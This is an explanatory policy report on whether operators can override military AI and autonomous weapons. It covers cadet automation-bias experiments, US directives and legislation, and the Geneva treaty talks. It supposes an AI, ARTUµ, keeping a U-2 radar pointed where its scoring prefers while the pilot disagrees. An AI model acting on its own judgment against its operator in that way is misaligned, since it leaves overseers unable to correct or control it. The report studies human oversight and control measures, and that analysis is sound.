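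*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, against 9.0% for the comparison group. The share who rejected correct advice was almost the same, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the comparison group.

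Kahn and colleagues describe both pairs of figures as covering only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the counts don't match that description. The cadets did 1,180 easy rounds and had AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 rounds. The analysis contains 516, so it must include nearly all the rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. Many of those who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the right answer and kept it. The 44% rejection rate is therefore not evidence that cadets reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

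The 3.9% figure, by contrast, understates how often people followed wrong advice, because about half of those rounds contained none. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated with a model that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed it. The cadets' advantage may be larger than this gap, because the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets got 77%. If these rates carried over to the easy rounds, cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, and the public about 35%.

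It is hard to say how much credit military training deserves for the difference. Cadets also knew more about AI, were more often men, and took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI widely familiar. The difference persisted after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, but West Point also selects its students, which may explain part of it. The cadets did respond sensibly to one cue, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, whereas the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

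### Advice on a question with no right answer

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examines a moral judgment, unlike the aircraft task, where a careful participant could find the answer in the picture. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human adviser, who helped with tasks such as validating targets. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing all the civilians led to the fewest deaths overall.

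When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 participants changed their answer. The robot adviser (49%) and the human adviser (48%) were about equally persuasive. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

These changes are not errors, since reasonable people disagree about the dilemma. Without a comparison group that received no advice, it is also unclear how many cadets would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. The result is still troubling for anyone who relies on human approval to bring moral judgment to a strike, because an officer whose view of acceptable civilian deaths moves with the latest recommendation is not much of an independent check. The finding also suggests that the problem arises with human advice as well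 as with machines, as it did on the Vincennes, where an officer trusted his sailors over his screen.

### From cadets to trained crews

None of these experiments tested an experienced crew with the AI it uses in operations. Trained crews know their equipment and have practised together, which should help them, but they are also tired, frightened and responsible for other people's lives. They may also watch a system work properly for months before it fails. A cadet who finishes a survey in 12 minutes experiences none of these conditions. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore more likely a best case than a typical result for a crew at the end of a long watch.

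The accidents have the opposite limitation, because they involved real crews but old machines. Engineers wrote the criteria Patriot used to classify a target as a missile, so the RAF board could examine them and recommend narrower ones. A program that learned to classify aircraft from examples may have no such criteria to examine or to teach to a crew. It may also make fewer mistakes, but crews may be more likely to miss the ones it does make. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The accidents' lessons about people should apply to newer systems better than their technical lessons do, because newer software doesn't make people less prone to expect an attack or to trust a colleague.

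There is even less evidence on sensor control. The accidents, and the experiments that had a right answer, all involved identifying objects, where an operator who disagrees with an AI is either right or wrong. A pilot who disagrees with an AI about where to point a radar is judging priorities, and none of these studies measured how well pilots do that.

As for remedies, Kahn and colleagues point to research in which the most effective designs made people verify an AI's output, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could encourage misplaced trust. One obvious way to make people check the output is to ask for their own answer first. Holbrook's experiment and the aircraft task both did this with every participant, so neither can show how much it helped. In Holbrook's experiment, people still gave up about half of their right answers.

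The Army could test its remedy by planting false tracks in a simulator and comparing crews that had extra practice with them against crews that had not. The changes made after 2003 were sensible, but Hawley's account of them includes no results from such a comparison.

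## What United States policy and legislation say about override

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, does not require every weapon to have a human override, but it makes approval simpler for certain defensive weapons that have one. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no updated text was public by early December. By then Congress was finishing a defence bill, for which a Senate committee had proposed much more specific wording on human intervention.

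### Where override appears in the directive

The word "override" occurs only once in the 2023 text, in the glossary, where the Department of Defense uses it to describe operator-supervised weapons. Under a separate entry, operators must be able to end an engagement even when the weapon system has failed. These definitions determine which weapons count as operator-supervised, but don't require anyone to build a weapon that way.

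Two design rules apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and each covers part of what an override does. One requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions, and feedback on the system's status. This is closer to shutdown than to override, and the rule sets no deadline for deactivation. A procedure that works only on the ground might satisfy it, even if nobody can deactivate the weapon in flight.

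The other is the rule that a weapon must stop or consult its operator if it can't stay within its intended limits of time and area. The weapon has to detect the problem itself. If it mistakes a fuel tanker for a missile launcher within those limits, the rule may not require it to stop.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

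The wording allows people to exercise this judgment long before an attack. It covers commanders as well as operators, and the use of force in general rather than each shot. A commander might study two weeks of radio signals, conclude that only hostile radars are transmitting in a stretch of desert, and send a loitering munition to hunt them for two hours. Nobody would select the radar it attacks, and perhaps nobody could call it off. Senior officials could still find that the commander had exercised appropriate judgment about the place, the duration and the type of target. They would have much less reason to accept the same plan next to a civilian airport.

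A more precise standard would be hard to write for both a ship's gun with five seconds to fire and a planned strike with two hours to spare. But the current wording's flexibility makes it very hard for an outsider to show that any weapon breaks the rule. In its review of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch objected that the text doesn't explain what level of human judgment is appropriate or make clear who will decide. The second objection is only partly right, because for weapons that need senior review, three high-ranking officials must verify that the design allows appropriate judgment.

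Human Rights Watch also noticed that the Pentagon had deleted several uses of the word "control", which the group prefers because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act of stopping a system. An unnamed Pentagon official said at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to remove it. The deletion they were discussing changed little, since the phrase concerned losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties, and designers must still guard against such interference. The official's answer is more revealing because it confirms that the Pentagon wants the standard to be judgment, which a commander can exercise before a launch and still have no control afterwards.

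### Why there is no general human-in-the-loop rule

Much of the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. A general human-in-the-loop rule would ban those weapons, including Patriot and Phalanx in their automatic modes. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense).

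The Pentagon has sometimes described its policy differently. In NOTUS's June 2026 article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official said the directive's position was that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such statement, though the official's description may still be fair as an account of practice. Just Security knew of no reports that the US had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it also knew of no Pentagon statement ruling this out. If practice is stricter than the directive, the Pentagon can relax that practice without amending the directive.

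### Weapons that skip the senior review

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. At the second review, the officials verify that operators have adequate training, that the controls are understandable, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Their checklist includes the procedures for deactivating functions but does not include an override.

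The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review.

| Exempt weapons | Must an operator be able to end an engagement? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No | They have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | Yes | They attack objects rather than people, to stop an attack that is very fast or very large |
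| Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Yes | They attack objects rather than people |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | No | They act against objects rather than people |

An override can exempt weapons in the second and third groups from the senior review. For example, a gun that defends a ship against missiles needs the review only if its crew can't end an engagement. This gives developers a reason to include an override. That reason doesn't apply to weapons that attack people, which need the review with or without one.

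The 2023 revision extended these exemptions to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in that exemption. A drone in enemy territory is in danger nearly all the time, so almost any weapon on it could count as defensive. He also pointed out that the rule treats tanks as objects, even though they usually have people inside.

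The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Even with a waiver, the weapon must allow appropriate human judgment, but no senior official has to verify that it does. Congress addressed these waivers in the previous year's defence act, and the Institute for Law & AI lists the provision among the act's notable AI measures.

Outsiders don't know how often the review takes place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and in January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. This secrecy makes the vague standard worse, because published decisions could have shown by example what "appropriate" means, even without a definition.

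### When the link to the operator fails

The 2023 directive has no separate rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to select their own targets after a loss of communications. The Pentagon dropped that rule, but the conditions for exemption from senior review have much the same effect. A drone that engages only targets an operator has selected while its link works, but looks for its own when the link fails, has an autonomous mode. It therefore needs senior review, though it could still be approved.

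Since 2023 the exemption for defending bases, ships and aircraft has included networked defences, in which the supervisor and the weapon can be in different places. Breaking Defense concludes that such a weapon may still fire when the network is down and nobody is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot did in 2003.

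The glossary supports a stricter reading. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operators end an engagement even if the system fails, and the Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If an enemy can jam the network that carries the only override, the weapon doesn't meet the definition and should lose its exemption. To keep the exemption, the weapon would need a second link, a person on site, or a design that holds fire when the network fails.

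Holding fire is a poor solution for missile defence, because an enemy could then get a missile through just by jamming the network. The Department also notes in its definition of failure that reducing the risk of failures doesn't mean never engaging targets. The stricter reading fits the text better, but it is unclear which reading the Department applies.

### An AI that controls only a sensor

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover ARTUµ on a U-2 today. The 2012 version, in force during the flight, also dealt with weapons. Even on an armed aircraft, the senior reviews would not have applied to an experimental flight, because the first review comes only before formal development.

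The answer probably changes if the same software runs the radar of an armed fighter in regular service. Under Department of Defense policy, the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate include acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets. The fighter would then need an understandable display and a way for the pilot to deactivate system functions. If dividing the radar's time counts as one of those functions, the pilot could switch the AI off. The Air Force has not said that Vudu's controls allow this.

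The directive still wouldn't guarantee that the pilot could overrule one of the AI's decisions while leaving the AI running. The directive protects human judgment over the use of force, which doesn't include pointing a radar.

This gap matters most when the sensor and the weapon are on different aircraft. Suppose ARTUµ finds a launcher and passes its location to a bomber crew. The directive covers the bomber's weapon but not ARTUµ, which chose which roads to watch. An article in Just Security predicts that such arrangements will become more common as autonomy is spread across networked platforms, and says the Pentagon should clarify how its categories apply to AI that plans or recommends attacks.

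Human Rights Watch mentions the criticism that early armed drones did not get a proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. Under the 2023 directive, a surveillance drone that gains both a weapon and the ability to select targets needs the same review as any other new autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies.

A broader Pentagon rule does cover sensors. In February 2020, ten months before the U-2 flight, the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for all of the department's AI. One of them, "governable", requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The 2023 directive repeats the principles for weapons, but they also apply to software that schedules a radar.

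The principle requires only that people be able to shut a system down when it behaves in unintended ways. If ARTUµ kept the radar pointed at the ground because its scoring made one more launcher worth the extra risk, it was working as its designers intended, and the principle wouldn't apply even if the pilot strongly disagreed. The principle also doesn't specify who must be able to deactivate the system, so the Air Force could comply without giving the pilot an override, as long as someone could cut ARTUµ off from the radar.

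### The January strategy and the June memorandum

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the strategy changed Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for putting the 2020 principles into practice. The programme is now to use AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The change targets restrictions set by suppliers, such as those at issue in the Pentagon's February dispute with the AI company Anthropic. It doesn't remove any control from an operator, and GAO still describes the 2020 principles as the programme's basis.

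The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

This definition applies to every kind of AI, so it would cover ARTUµ. It is broader than the 2020 principle, since corrective action could mean changing one decision as well as shutting the system down. But it doesn't specify who must be able to act, or how quickly. A pilot who can take back the radar within two seconds has control in this sense, and arguably so does an engineer who reads the flight's records the next morning and retrains the program. The engineer's correction may be soon enough if the radar only wasted some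 of its time, but it would be too late if a missile had hit someone.

The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording is unclear on whether a company could keep the ability to disable a system if the government approved. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

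These rules restrict the supplier's ability to turn off the software, but not the operator's. If a company discovers that its latest update makes targeting software mistake ambulances for missile launchers, and it can't turn the software off itself, it has to reach an official who can. That keeps the decision within the chain of command, but the armed forces then need their own people who understand the warning and can act on it at any hour.

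### Revised targeting doctrine

Also in June, Bloomberg reported on a revision of US targeting doctrine that it had seen in internal documents, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). Sputnik's fuller summary, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), reports that people initiate actions under current rules, but the new doctrine raises the possibility of moving to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of US adversaries might require fully autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision resulted from several years of study.

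Both summaries come from Russian outlets, one of them state-run, and both are translations, so the exact wording is uncertain. If they are roughly right, the Pentagon is considering a move from prior approval to override, meaning an attack would go ahead unless the supervisor stopped it. "Under human control" could also mean that the AI proposes an attack and a person approves it, which would be a much smaller change. Either way, the summaries describe a possible future, not an authority that commanders already have.

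### The missing update

NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. The latest public version still appears to be the one from January 2023. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules may be secret.

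The memorandum instructs the Pentagon to make the directive consistent with a policy that includes both controllable AI and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official could cite the first aim to add an override requirement, or the second to shorten the senior review.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, feared a hasty rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) put six questions, some with several parts:

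- how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to bases and airspace abroad
- how it was balancing speed against the risk that adversaries would manipulate the systems to cause friendly fire or civilian harm
- what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host US forces
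- whether and how often allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory
- which staff dealt with civilian harm, particularly in the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

He asked for answers by 26 June. When NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter, he had not heard back.

None of the six questions is directly about whether operators will be able to stop a weapon, although Gallego expressed concern about any change that limits human judgment. The first question is the most useful, because the current directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. An answer might have shown whether the Pentagon planned to cover such software.

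Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to put reliability first. Reliability makes an override less necessary, but it doesn't give an operator a way to stop the occasional bad attack. Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it plans a new headquarters, which would bring together the services' separate drone efforts and begin operating by October 2027.

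### Who checks that the rules work

The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the work on the 2020 principles, while the services carry out much of it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on the GAO report, says that the office had filled only three of its ten posts for this work as of February 2026. In the same month the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to resolve problems with the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken precedence.

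Since August 2025, the office's chief has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary, who is more senior. GAO recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define the council's roles and how often it meets.

These figures mean a central office is less likely to notice a system that lacks a working off switch, though they measure only staff and plans and can't show that any particular system lacks one. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request also proposed cutting the funding of its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That office oversees realistic trials of new weapons, and the planted faults described earlier would fit naturally into those trials.

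### What Congress considered

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add specific requirements. Systems would need:

- supervision by human operators
- methods for intervention or termination
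- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Most of the language came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow the military down.

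The first two requirements would go well beyond the directive. Some defensive weapons currently qualify for an exemption because an operator can end an engagement. The draft would make some method of intervention compulsory, even for weapons that now pass the senior review without one.

The requirement is less clear for a missile that guides itself after launch and has no link to the aircraft that fired it. It adds little if the control only has to work before launch, but many ordinary missiles would not meet it if the control must also work in flight. Manual control raises a similar question for drones, because an operator can't take over one that has lost its link.

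The records could be at least as valuable as the controls. The most important question left unanswered after the U-2 flight was whether the pilot and ARTUµ had ever disagreed about the radar. Records of what the software chose and why would help answer such questions about targeting. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could provide evidence that accident inquiries lack.

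The draft also requires that people be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) connects this phrase with a provision from Senator Mark Kelly. Responsibility alone is a weak safeguard because a commander can be fully responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop, so the requirement for a method of intervention matters more.

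On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a compromise between the two chambers (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Its first two titles cover procurement and research. Their section headings include autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, but none indicates a rule on human intervention. A rule could well be elsewhere in the bill, since an earlier committee draft put its section on updating the policy for autonomous systems in a later title, on cyberspace.

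It is therefore unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's requirements on intervention, manual control and records survived. If they did, they would bind the Pentagon only once the bill became law. NOTUS noted that the Senate's text did not specify what human judgment would involve, so Congress could write the Pentagon's vague phrase into law without defining it.

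## What other governments and the treaty talks say

Few governments have promised that a person will be able to intervene after activating any autonomous weapon. General policies on military AI, which cover sensors and targeting software as well as weapons, usually require some way to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways. Stronger proposals on human control, including those in the UN talks in Geneva, apply only to weapons that select and attack targets.

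### National policies and the 2023 declaration

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. One of them, governability, requires that people be able to intervene when a system shows unintended behaviour, such as by disengaging or deactivating it. Like the Pentagon's nearly identical 2020 principle, it doesn't cover a system that works as intended but makes a choice its operator disagrees with.

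The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepts either real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. A loitering munition with no link to its operator could therefore comply if a commander had restricted where, when and what it could attack.

The US government launched the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should have safeguards against failures. It lists deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour only as an example of a suitable response, so a state could presumably rely on a weapon that stops by itself.

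China came closer to requiring an override in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: the weapon is lethal, it carries out its whole task without human intervention or control, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn to do things people did not expect. China described an acceptable weapon as one that stays under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

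The wording seems to require a weapon to have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. If so, a weapon that nobody can stop would escape the ban as long as it could tell soldiers from civilians, but it wouldn't be acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it. Many ordinary guided missiles fit neither category once they leave the aircraft.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law of war but wanted each state to decide its "forms and methods". In earlier papers for the talks, Russia wrote that either a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and deactivate an autonomous weapon, which means the override could belong to another machine.

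In a general statement on 3 September, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), India's delegate said the draft paragraphs on the human role were in good shape but wanted more work on the practical measures. The statement leaves open whether an operator must be able to intervene.

| Text | Must a person be able to intervene after activation? | Does it reach sensor control and target recommendation? |
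|---|---|---|
| NATO principles | Yes, but only against unintended behaviour | Yes, both |
| British policy | No, if limits set in advance are enough | No, though the ministry's general AI principles do |
| Political Declaration | Not necessarily, since deactivation is one example of a safeguard | Yes, both |
| China's 2022 paper | Yes, for a weapon to be acceptable | No |
| Russia's 2026 statement | Each state decides | Only as part of a weapon system |
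| India's 2026 statement | No clear answer | No |

### What the Geneva talks cover

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired an expert group that drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

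*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, gives the report's definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair stated for the record that what matters is what a system can do. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count even when its crew runs it in semi-automatic mode, because it can also fire by itself. Adding an override wouldn't take a weapon out of the definition either, since the weapon could still attack if nobody used it.

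The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that military staff have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. This distinction is close to the one in the Pentagon's directive, and it would put the Harpy, which seeks out and attacks radars, inside the definition.

Sensors are harder to classify. Earlier drafts of the definition covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the adopted version covers components "operating together". The chair said the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors and weapons the data that leads to an attack may come from a different sensor each time. On his reading, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can contribute to an attack, and governments might then have to give it the legal review they give new weapons.

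On Sari's reading, if ARTUµ had sent the launchers' locations straight to a drone that attacks by itself, the U-2's radar could have been part of an autonomous weapon system. If ARTUµ had sent them to a bomber crew who chose the target, the definition would have covered neither the radar nor any software that recommended targets to the crew. Even if the radar were covered, a legal review alone would not give the pilot an override.

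### Which words governments fought over

In 2025, the chair asked governments whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can exercise control beforehand (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). By September 2026, even governments that wanted strong wording accepted that control need not be constant and direct. They disagreed about what people must still be able to do after activation.

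The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should make sure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a munition that switches itself off after two hours would meet this requirement even if nobody could switch it off sooner.

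In the last week of talks the chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from an attack's expected effects that it will comply with the law. In the United Nations' automatic transcript of the debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy this wording with a good-faith decision before launch, regardless of whether the commander could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway made a similar point, that the law requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Israel had the opposite objection, that the wording might require a human decision for each use of a weapon.

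Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that an air-defence crew with seconds to react could not meaningfully intervene, and that the phrase contradicted the idea of autonomy. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, and added that an autonomous weapon might be able to abort an attack after its operator no longer can.

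Norway read Ireland's phrase to mean that people must be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one, not that they must control it constantly. This is a sensible rule for a munition that flies around for hours, but it doesn't answer Singapore's point. If an airliner appears in front of an interceptor two seconds from impact, the law may well require a new judgment that nobody has time to make.

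Governments also argued about whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment", and the second version prevailed. Pakistan thought it could suggest that a machine might control itself. Britain supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls on a weapon. That view fits Britain's 2022 policy, since a geographic limit built into the software is a control but doesn't involve a person during the attack.

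China's contribution is surprising because its 2022 paper set a much stricter standard, that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. In the contribution, China called human control a core element and supported the first word order, but it wanted developers to include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities only "as needed". Its example was small weapons that deactivate automatically when they lose their connection.

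### The safeguards that disappeared

The December draft had also called for limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. The chair later removed the limit on the number of attacks. Denmark welcomed this, while Nigeria and Norway wanted the limit back. Norway regarded it as a very practical safeguard, because a person would have to authorise the weapon again each time it reached its limit. China wanted to keep only the reference to types of targets, and Israel wanted to present all the measures as examples that states could use where appropriate.

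The chair's revised draft of 3 September added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors people should consider. According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka warned that the words could turn a legal duty into an operational preference, and that commanders could use them to excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting.

The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared the adopted report with the chair's June draft. It found that the adopted report had dropped the limit on the number of attacks, a rule against substantially changing a weapon's targets or mission limits during operation unless a person makes or authorises the change, and a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Israel had argued that the law requires only a reasonable assessment of expected harm, and the United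 States had argued that the ban repeated another paragraph. Austria replied that nobody had objected to the ban while it was in the draft.

These deletions matter for override because limits set in advance are the main alternative to it. Israel argued that people can control a weapon through measures taken before its use, which is reasonable, but its proposal would have made each of those measures optional. A weapon with neither an override nor firm limits could then be consistent with the text, as long as its use complied with existing law.

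The adopted report still requires control and human judgment and includes measures for exercising them, according to the chair's summary for the preparatory meeting. The summary does not make clear whether timely deactivation is one of those measures. Turkey said for the record that it understands the text not to require constant direct human control. Campaigners were disappointed but did not reject the outcome, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

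### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that combine bans, limits and human supervision. It told the September meeting that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It said the law of war does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Limits on duration and area help because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. Someone who has studied a stretch of road for two weeks can say a good deal about who will be on it in the next hour, but much less about the whole province over the next three days.

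In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC explains why it wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects are legitimate targets only because of how someone is using them. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time a weapon strikes it, but a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object in that time.

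The ICRC also proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

Human supervision is meant to deal with situations that the people setting the limits can't foresee. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for effective human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation, and in September it insisted that all the draft's measures, including deactivation, should be compulsory. It noted that the wording required only that users be able to do these things, not that they intervene in every attack. The proposal concerns autonomous weapons, so it would not directly regulate an unarmed aircraft's radar or software that recommends targets to a person.

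### How limits can do the work of an override

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a drone with several missiles is searching for enemy vehicles. For every 2,000 square-kilometre-hours of searching, it finds ten proper targets and mistakes one civilian vehicle for a target. A supervisor catches 60% of these mistakes and never cancels a proper attack, but cannot intervene if the enemy jams the link.

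| Limits and supervision | Proper attacks | Wrongful attacks, link working | Wrongful attacks, link jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km² for 5 hours, no override | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 400 km² for 5 hours, with override | 10 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 km² for 2 hours, no override | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 km² for 2 hours, with override | 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The tighter limits prevent more wrongful attacks than the override does, and they still work when the link is down. But they also prevent nine of the ten proper attacks. Both rows without an override have one wrongful attack for every ten proper ones, so the limits only make the operation smaller. To improve the ratio, a commander has to choose an area with few civilians or a type of target that the software rarely confuses with anything else. The ICRC's restriction on targets is therefore probably more valuable than a short flight time alone.

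In missile defence, limits can do most of what an override is supposed to do. The narrower missile criteria that the RAF board wanted after the Tornado shootdown are one such limit. For a munition that searches for hours, limits are better as a supplement to an override, because they can't account for a column of refugees entering the area after launch.

The same is true of a sensor. The Air Force could have required ARTUµ to search the sky at least once every 20 seconds. This would have guaranteed the pilot some protection without an override, but the pilot still couldn't have reacted to new information. None of the proposals in Geneva would require even this limit for an unarmed aircraft.

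### What the November conference decided

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Halfway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots gave its count in a headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

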